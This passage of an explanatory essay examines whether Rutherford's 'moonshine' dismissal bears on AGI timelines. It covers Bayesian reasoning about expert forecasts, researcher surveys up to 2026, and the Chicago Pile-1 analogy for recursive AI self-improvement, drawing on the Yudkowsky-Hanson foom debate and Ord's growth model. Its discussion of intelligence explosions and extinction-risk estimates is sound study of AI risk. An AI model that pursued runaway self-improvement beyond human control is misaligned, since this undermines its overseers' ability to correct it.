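Russell makes the case without using the Rutherford story in his 2019 article. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. He gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, and says nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

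Hanson disputes the fourth premise. He writes that nobody can yet describe the AI systems in question, so Russell's warning is more like a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500 than a report of an asteroid. Someone warned in 1500 could do little except gather general resources and wait to learn more. The objection depends on how much people know at the time. In 1500 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, whereas by 1934 Szilard knew what kind of reaction to look for and could try to keep it secret. Hanson made the comparison when even Russell expected to wait eighty years, and it becomes weaker as AI systems become available to study.

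### How the target moved

For several years after 2014, Russell kept saying that AGI was a long way off. He said so in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021). In *If We Succeed* (spring 2022), he called it overly optimistic to think that more data or computing power would be enough for AGI, and described the language programs of the day as brittle and often parrot-like. But he also reported that the vast majority of AI researchers expected human-level AI within the century, so Brooks's estimate of "centuries" was already a minority view.

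OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate hearing that its abilities had surprised him. He said that he and many other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was "decades or even centuries away", but now believed it could be "within a few years or decades" (Hendrix's *Transcript*, 2023). He was most worried about the shorter end of that range, perhaps five years, because it would leave too little time to prepare. Russell also testified at the hearing, which was about how to regulate AI. Nine years earlier, he had written that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

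Chivers noticed the same change. When he was researching a book on AI risk in 2017, the people he met gave timelines in decades. By 2025, nobody he had spoken to at an AI company expected transformative AI to take more than ten years. As of late 2026, staff at the leading laboratories say publicly that they expect superintelligence within years.

Few people who build these systems now put AGI centuries away, so the moonshine argument has few of its original opponents left. Chivers compared Rutherford to Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who called the idea that AI might wipe out humanity "preposterously ridiculous". But LeCun was dismissing a danger, not a source of power as Rutherford was. Someone could expect AGI next year and still agree with LeCun, and the speed of Szilard's insight would not rebut their view.

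Some scholars now draw on a later part of the nuclear story. Hatz describes several studies of the years from 1938 to 1945, when scientists already knew that a bomb was possible in theory and some of them tried to control or prevent it. These studies implicitly assume that researchers can see AGI coming, so they do not rely on the Rutherford story. However, the laboratories' forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are also expert predictions, and anyone who distrusts experts about timing because of Rutherford's example in 1933 has some reason to distrust these forecasts too.

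## How much does one failed prediction show about AGI?

A single error like Rutherford's is enough to show that an eminent scientist's word is not proof that AGI is impossible, even if every other dismissal in history was right. But Rutherford was wrong only if he said "ever", as in A. S. Eve's version of the remark. In the *New York Times* version, he was right about the physics of 1933, so he is not a counterexample.

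The conclusion is also only that the probability of AGI is above zero, which few AI researchers deny. When the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, only 3.9 per cent thought AGI was impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey.

### Predictions that nobody retells

Russell replied to Brooks that the decisive idea can come soon after experts dismiss a technology, and one example does show that this can happen. To judge how likely it is with AI, we would need to know how often it has happened among all the technologies that experts have dismissed. Famous stories are a poor guide to that rate. People retell Rutherford's remark because he seems to have been wrong, and they have less reason to retell a physicist's correct dismissal of an invention that never came.

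Many early hopes for atomic energy deserved skepticism. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. A few years later the press claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world. In 1922 the Cambridge physicist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could take the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. Badash and colleagues, who collected these examples, note that radium never powered vehicles or heated homes.

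A physicist who predicted every New Year's Day from 1903 to 1942 that no nuclear reactor would run within five years would have been right 35 times and wrong five times. The five mistakes would all have come at the end, when the answer mattered. So experts' dismissals can be very accurate on average and still give no warning. Rutherford's September 1933 speech counts as correct by the same five-year standard.

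Optimistic predictions have failed too. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that a method would be found "for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades". Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, as fission does. Seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity.

AI has a similar history. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, wrote that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Levin and Maas (2020) recount in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*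 that DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what we would now call AGI. They think the agency misjudged how much basic science was still missing.

Bold predictions about AI still fail. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger that scores public predictions, marks four of its five settled predictions as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

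Simon's failed prediction is no better a reason to ignore anyone who says AGI is close than Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is to ignore anyone who says it is far off. In both arguments, people choose the example because the expert was so badly wrong.

### Which interval applies to AI?

Even in Rutherford's case, the length of the wait depends on which event you count to. Szilard had his idea no more than a few weeks after the speech, but the bomb, which depended on the unforeseen discovery of fission, took almost twelve years.

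According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the world's physicists and chemists took four years to notice that the uranium in their experiments was splitting. But once the news of fission was out, in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Even without Szilard's earlier idea, physicists would still have thought of a chain reaction long before anyone could build a reactor. Russell's "hours" therefore measure how long it took to think of a chain reaction, which was easier than discovering fission.

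Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

Which interval suits AI depends on what AI still lacks. If AGI needs a discovery as basic as fission, the comparable period is 1933 to 1938, and we can learn little from its length, since nobody in 1933 could have predicted it. If researchers already have the main ideas and need only engineering and computing power, the better comparison is with the four years from fission to the first reactor, or the six and a half to the bomb. An interval of hours would fit only if existing computers needed just a single idea that somebody could put to work at once, as with the lumps of uranium in Yudkowsky's thought experiment.

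In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI most likely still needed basic research, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They would have expected such funding if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. That has since changed. Todd's review of recent AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Researchers remain divided about what is missing. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent said current methods are enough, and 26 per cent said they might be.

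### What a dismissal is worth

Experts' dismissals still count for something. How much depends on how much more often experts dismiss technologies that are far off than technologies that are near. Here is an example with invented figures. Before hearing from any expert, you give a technology a 20 per cent chance of being near. Experts dismiss 60 per cent of technologies that are near and 90 per cent of those that are far off. Out of 100 such technologies:

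- 20 are near, and experts dismiss 12 of them.
- 80 are far off, and experts dismiss 72 of them.

Experts dismiss 84 in all, and 12 of those are near. So a dismissal should lower your estimate from 20 per cent to about 14:

P(near, given a dismissal) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.14

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. The dismissal is weak evidence, but ignoring it would be a mistake.

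Eight of the 16 technologies that experts do not dismiss are near, so if experts do not dismiss a technology, your estimate of the chance that it is near should rise from 20 per cent to 50. With these figures, your estimate should change much more when experts take a technology seriously than when they scoff at it.

A second dismissal would lower the estimate further, from 14 per cent to 10, but only if the second expert had judged independently. Experts who read the same papers and use the same equipment tend to make the same mistakes. The American scientists who backed Rutherford in 1933 judged the same kind of experiment he did, so their agreement added little.

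Rutherford's case is evidence about only one of the figures, the share of near technologies that experts dismiss. Suppose you knew nothing about this share and guessed 50 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook rule for learning from few cases, would raise the guess to 67 per cent after one dismissal of a technology that turned out to be near. If the other figures stay the same, the chance that a dismissed technology is near then rises from about 12 per cent to about 16. This rough estimate overstates the effect of one failed prediction, because the rule assumes a randomly chosen case, which Rutherford's was not.

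### Fermi's 10 per cent

The argument for preparing early does not depend on a high probability. Rabi made this point in early 1939, when he told Fermi that a 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction was not remote if they might die of it. Rabi's reply supports early preparation better than Rutherford's speech does.

At first Fermi wanted Szilard to publish the idea, which would also have revealed it to Germany. If Anyone Builds It recounts that even after Fermi agreed to secrecy, he stayed sceptical almost until he ran the first reactor.

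Rabi accepted Fermi's 10 per cent and disagreed about what to do with it, so he did not have to show that Fermi was wrong. Someone who makes the moonshine argument asks people to distrust the expert without giving them a better estimate, whereas Rabi used the expert's own number. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten, so Fermi's estimate was not a failed prediction in the way that "never" would have been.

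Suppose a precaution would cut the harm by a fifth if the danger turned out to be real. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the precaution is worth taking as long as its burden is no more than 2 per cent of the harm. For the physicists, the burden of secrecy was some delayed papers, while the harm they feared was a German atomic bomb. If the chance is one in a million, the burden can be no more than a five-millionth of the harm, so Rabi's reply does not justify worrying about everything that could conceivably kill us.

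The reply leaves out some steps. Fermi was estimating the chance of a chain reaction, and for that to kill anyone, somebody also had to build a bomb and use it. Similarly, to estimate the risk, someone who gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving soon still has to multiply that by the chance that it does great harm.

AI researchers have also estimated the chance of the harm itself. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*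 (2026).

These figures, like Fermi's, are guesses about something nobody has measured. Fermi's guess was soon replaced by a measurement, when Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a count of the neutrons that fission releases by April 1939 and found enough for a chain reaction. There is no comparable experiment that would settle the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Would anyone see it coming?

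The case for preparing early also depends on how much warning people would get. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that there would be no warning that everyone accepted. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. 75 per cent of the students who sat alone responded to the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky explains that people fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to dispute, as the smoke was.

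Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who were about to succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium would not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he achieved one with it. Yudkowsky argues that if the leaders of a field cannot see success coming, researchers with average knowledge are even less likely to see it. An expert who says "fifty years" often means only that he doesn't see how to do it, and not seeing how feels the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty years away.

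He had also tried this on a panel of AI experts who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was that a robot would not put away the dishes without breaking them. The other was that AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new method raised the best Winograd score from 50–60 per cent to about 70. The prediction had not yet failed, but it looked much less safe.

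Selection is again the obvious objection, because Yudkowsky chose two pioneers who were wrong about their own work, and he grants that other people said "decades" and were right. Fermi is also a weaker example than Wright, because he was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when it would happen. Yudkowsky believed Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, which would have been a better example, but he admitted he had lost the reference.

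The nuclear history also includes something like an alarm. Ord notes that the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge fission explosions on 29 April 1939, more than six years before the Trinity test. But what followed partly supports Yudkowsky, since the American programme then spent most of three years in a badly run committee with few resources, despite President Roosevelt's support.

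Another objection is that failing to see something coming is not evidence that it is near. One reader of the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need twenty more. That estimate is correct and you get no warning before the winning roll, but the chance that the next roll is the last is only 5 per cent. If AGI had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, we would always expect to wait about twenty years, with a 40 per cent chance that it would arrive within ten. On those figures it would be wrong to say that AGI is imminent, but also unwise to put off preparing.

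### How AI forecasts have fared

AI now has a forecasting record of its own, so nobody has to rely on physicists and aviators. The longest series is a survey of researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio gives the years by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of this:

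| Survey | 50 per cent chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait for AGI shrank by 27 years over an eight-year period. The largest shift came in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT was apparently some kind of alarm for many of them, but it did not produce the agreement that a fire alarm would. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 22 per cent of researchers said that AGI already exists and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. More than half expected a longer wait or gave some other answer.

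Forecast dates have not always moved closer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an earlier survey in which the median expert saw an even chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected. The two surveys asked different people, and small differences in the question can change the answers a great deal. In 2024, AI Impacts got a date of 2042 when it asked when AI could automate every task, and 2098 when it asked about every occupation. Respondents asked about occupations had to answer questions about several particular jobs first, which may have led them to put full automation later, but 56 years is a large gap for this to explain. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, prefers to report a range, from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an 80 per cent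 chance by 2103.

It is also unclear which way the samples are biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably had too few researchers from the leading companies, who tend to expect AGI sooner, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

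Mathematics gives the clearest test so far. In the 2024 survey, Todd reports, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems, which its AI agents had found. Todd himself had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The 2054 forecast also conflicted with another in the survey, that machines could do every task better than people by 2042, since those tasks include mathematics.

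Todd scored forecasts from the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.

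Forecasters have since raised some estimates, but not all of them. In a panel survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a new model reached three hours and six minutes. Yet the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, since the system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

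Forecasters who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They overestimated AI's progress on a programming test and underestimated it on a hacking test. They expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $16 billion a year, about half the true figure, and public concern about technology to be three times as high as it was. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on national income or employment by now.

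These scores are better evidence about AI than Rutherford's speech, because the forecasters wrote down their numbers beforehand and nobody picked the forecasts for having failed. But a dozen misses may amount to only one or two separate surprises, because 18 months of faster AI progress than people expected can make forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all too low. Results that beat a forecast for 2026 also don't refute a forecast of AGI in 2050, since someone can accept all of them and still think that skill at tests is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most people's jobs.

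## How is self-improving AI supposed to resemble a chain reaction?

People who expect an intelligence explosion once AI can do AI research often explain the idea with Chicago Pile-1, the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started on 2 December 1942. The reaction had always levelled off before, but one more small adjustment made it keep growing.

### Inside Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's team built the pile in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists 45,000 graphite blocks weighing 330 tonnes, about 5 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them easier to capture, and each new layer raised the multiplication factor, k. Wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k down during construction. Fermi had calculated that without the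 rods k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

With the 57th layer in place, the team pulled out the last rod in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose for a few minutes and then settled. A few uranium nuclei are always splitting by themselves, and their neutrons start chains that die out if k is below 1. At k = 0.9, a hundred of these neutrons lead to 90 in the next round, then 81, then 73, and the total comes to a thousand. On average, a chain that starts with one neutron has this many in all:

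1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. So the closer k came to 1, the higher the neutron level rose before it settled.

At 3:25 p.m. Fermi had the rod pulled out another foot and predicted that this time the neutron level would keep climbing. It did, with k at 1.0006, according to the Nuclear Museum. In Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, Fermi announces that the reaction is self-sustaining. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, a rise of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000 times. The pile had no cooling system or radiation shielding, according to the American Physical Society's history, but it was producing only half a watt.

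With k at 1.0006, each round of fissions is only 0.06 per cent larger than the one before. The number of rounds needed for a doubling, using natural logarithms, is:

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155

If 1,155 rounds take two minutes, the generation time is about a tenth of a second.

That figure is an average over two kinds of neutron. More than 99 per cent are prompt neutrons, which leave a nucleus at the moment it splits. In a reactor that slows its neutrons, each prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to cause another fission. The other 0.65 per cent or so are delayed neutrons, which the fragments give off as they decay, often many seconds later. These few neutrons account for nearly all of the average. If they take 15 seconds, for example, they add 0.65 per cent of 15 seconds, or about a tenth of a second, to the generation time.

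Without delayed neutrons, the pile's reaction would have died out. With prompt neutrons alone, k was about 0.994, so a chain of them ended after an average of about 170 neutrons, and the reaction could grow further only when more delayed neutrons appeared. Lecture notes from West Texas A&M University explain that operators of power reactors still keep k below 1 for prompt neutrons and let delayed neutrons push it above 1, because the reaction then grows slowly enough to control.

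If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, a doubling would still have taken 1,155 rounds, but at a thousandth of a second each, they would have lasted only about 1.2 seconds. The pile's 16,000-fold rise would have taken about 16 seconds. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second for this case, which would require rounds of less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The lecture notes' figure of a thousandth of a second per round makes 1.2 seconds the better estimate. In the same notes' calculation for k = 1.01, neutrons multiply 22,000-fold in one second.

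The reaction becomes prompt critical, meaning that prompt neutrons alone can sustain it, when k exceeds 1 by about 0.65 per cent. If Anyone Builds It describes this narrow margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. A pile that went prompt critical could heat up fast enough to wreck itself, but it would not explode like an atomic bomb, in which Yudkowsky puts k at around 2.3.

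### Improvements in place of neutrons

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a blog debate, mostly from late 2008, about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, a takeoff they call "foom". Yudkowsky told the story of the pile and then asked what the "average neutron multiplication factor" of a self-improving AI would be. In the analogy, each fission corresponds to an improvement in the AI, and the multiplication factor, k, is the number of further improvements that each one makes possible.

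The pile interested Yudkowsky because its behavior changed abruptly even though its builders were repeating the same simple step, adding a 57th layer much like the 56th. At k = 0.9994, the average chain dies out after about 1,700 neutrons, while at k = 1.0006 the reaction grows until something stops it. AI developers might similarly make many modest improvements with modest results, then make one more and get a very different result.

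Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. One fission is much like another, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to think of a new one each time. An AI's k would therefore be an average over very dissimilar events, and would be meaningful only if improvements led to other improvements fairly regularly.

He illustrated a k below 1 with a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. An optimizing compiler also makes the translated program faster, and it can do this to its own code. Normally this works only once. The new compiler runs faster but knows no new tricks, so when it processes its own code again, it produces the same program. Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler that always ran out of time before it had tried every trick. If the first pass made it 20 per cent faster, it could get 20 per cent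 more optimizing done in the next pass, and so on:

20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + … = 20% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25%

The compiler is 20 per cent faster after one pass, 24 per cent after two and 24.8 per cent after three, and it never gains more than 25 per cent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

This is the same sum as for the neutrons in the pile before it went critical. Whenever k stays below 1, the loop multiplies the first gain by 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 1.25 at k = 0.2, 2 at k = 0.5 and 10 at k = 0.9. At k = 0.9, the compiler's first gain of 20 per cent would grow to 200 per cent, making it three times as fast as when it started. So AI could gain a great deal from improving itself without an explosion.

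It may also be hard to tell from the first few rounds which side of the threshold a process is on. After five rounds, the total gain is 4.1 times the first gain if k is 0.9, and 6.1 times if k is 1.1. After fifty rounds, the totals are 9.9 and 1,164 times the first gain.

EURISKO, a program the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, worked on itself more thoroughly than a compiler does. It relied on rules of thumb and used some of them to propose changes to others, including the rules for making changes. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO designed fleets for Traveller, a space-war game, and became champion without ever having played against a person. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped it prune its rules.

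EURISKO shows that a program can rewrite even the part of itself that does the rewriting and still have a k below 1. It is less clear why it stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics. Hanson answered that Lenat had his own explanation, which led him to start Cyc, a project to give computers a huge amount of everyday knowledge. Hanson found that explanation plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had not said what was wrong with it.

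Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. In the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small AI project to do better.

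Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's k was far below 1, because most of the work of invention happens in parts of the brain that a computer mouse doesn't help. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but typing and editing were only a tenth as much of the work as he thought. The real gain would be 2 per cent, which would hardly speed up the development of the next tool. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would not face this limit. This explains well why Engelbart's loop was weak, but it doesn't show that an AI's loop would be strong enough to raise k above 1.

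### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used k to sort the main views about self-improving AI. He called k the "return on investment" for neutrons and asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

He called the view that k is below 1 the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, each further step takes exponentially more work, so improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work. For example, a thousand units of work would yield 6.908 units of improvement. Putting those back in would raise the total to 6.915, and later rounds would add almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's scenario for a fizzle, people could build AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one, and employing people would be cheaper.

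If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as people invest the proceeds of old inventions in new ones. AI would contribute to this process and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that a world economy with machine workers would take between a month and a year to double.

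Yudkowsky specified a *prompt* k well above 1 for the "intelligence explosion". An AI that rewrites its software, or buys time on more computers, can benefit almost immediately. If it needs faster chips, it may have to wait for somebody to build a factory, much as the pile had to wait for its delayed neutrons. If k exceeded 1 only with the improvements that depend on new factories included, AI could still sustain its own growth, but only as fast as people could build the factories.

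Yudkowsky expected a high k based on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence do not become exponentially harder to achieve. People have also never been able to use their inventions to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. He admitted that his short account of evolution was "incredibly oversimplified", and wrote in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy with the pile. The pile illustrates what k means and why it matters whether k is above 1, but estimating k for AI requires other evidence.

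### Hanson's replies

Hanson accepted that tools can help to improve other tools and that this contributes to economic growth, but he thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He pointed out that it is easy to write a model with a feedback loop, leave out diminishing returns, and get growth that accelerates to infinity. For a real foom, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything working against it.

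Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had argued that the pace of history changes most when something improves the process that produces improvements, as writing and science did for human thought. Hanson replied that writing seems a poor explanation for farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. He thought industry owed more to networks of specialists than to a scientific way of thinking. Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, and that farming had led to writing and specialized professions, which then sped up everything else. That account is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any invention eventually leads to others.

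Hanson asked why only changes to the design of a mind should count as recursive, when many inventions make further inventions easier. He doubted that an AI with full power to rewrite itself would have the wisdom to do it well. Yudkowsky believed that evolution had designed the human brain so badly that much better minds must be possible. Hanson agreed that large improvements probably existed, but said this was no evidence that anyone could find many of them quickly. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

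Hanson also objected that useful innovations leak. People have copied each other's good ideas since humans learned to talk, which limits how far ahead the first person to have an idea can get. He expected AIs to copy each other too. This is a strong objection to the idea that one AI would overtake everyone else, but it does not show that k would be low for AI as a whole. An improvement that many AIs could build on might lead to more improvements than one that a single project kept secret.

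### The growth equation

Neither of them had a way to measure k. More recent work on self-improvement often uses an equation from the economics of growth, in which the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines it in detail. The author is Toby Ord, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and the research organisation Forethought published the paper on its website in August 2026. The equation is:

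dA/dt = c × Aʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r determines how much faster progress becomes as capability grows. Doubling the capability doubles the rate of progress when r is 1, less than doubles it when r is below 1, and more than doubles it when r is above 1.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling of capability takes one year:

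| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | takes 41 per cent longer | 75 years |
| 1 | takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.1 | takes 7 per cent less time | 7.5 years |
| 2 | takes half the time | just under 2 years |

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. When r is 2, they take 1 year, then a half, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two years. The curve therefore has a vertical asymptote, a date at which modeled capability becomes infinite. When r is 1.1, that date comes after about 15 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model must stop fitting the facts by that date, though capability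 may have risen enormously before then.

One way to estimate r starts from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. In this model, two effects hold back progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. New ideas also become harder to find as technology advances, and β measures how quickly this happens. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently it uses them, then doubling A also doubles the number of researchers. This gives:

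r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.4, r would be 1.3, but if β were 0.9, r would be 0.8. Ord points out that this version describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI could also work on making itself smarter, so the model may underestimate the possible growth.

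A chain reaction with a fixed k and a fixed generation time corresponds to r = 1, because twice as many neutrons cause twice as many fissions per second. The constant c is ln k divided by the generation time. A higher k or a shorter generation time makes the growth faster, but it is still exponential, even in a bomb, until the material flies apart.

People can easily confuse the threshold at r = 1 with the one at k = 1. The reaction keeps itself going if k is above 1, and its percentage growth rate also keeps rising if r is above 1. Suppose that AI improves in rounds of equal length and that k is the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's gain. Then k falls towards 1 if r is between 0 and 1, stays constant if r is 1, and keeps rising if r is above 1.

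AI would grow faster than exponentially only if k rose as the process went on or the rounds got shorter. Neither happened in Chicago Pile-1. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an unknown effect that made k climb with the neutron level, from 1.0006 to 1.02, before anyone could react, and suggests that part of Chicago would now be uninhabitable. A rising k and shorter rounds are both plausible for AI, since a better AI researcher might make larger improvements and make them sooner.

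### The length of each round

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if an AI that became one per cent better could use the improvement straight away. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help to build the next. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His main finding is that capability cannot have a vertical asymptote unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

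The case of r = 2 shows why. If capability A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a yearly rate of A², it becomes infinite after exactly one year. Suppose instead that AI improves in yearly rounds, adding A² to its capability at the end of each. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before then and each adds a finite amount. The same argument applies to any formula for the gains, even if the rounds get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

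Capability can become infinite in a finite time if the rounds of self-improvement shorten without limit. If they take half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. Even if each round adds only 1 to capability, the total becomes infinite by the end of the year. Ord proves that such an asymptote occurs if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity.

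There is an asymptote only if the total length of all the rounds is finite, and shortening every round doesn't guarantee that. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains. If the nth round takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ of a year, which is barely shorter, the total is finite. The AI's gains would then add up to infinity within that time even if they shrank to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

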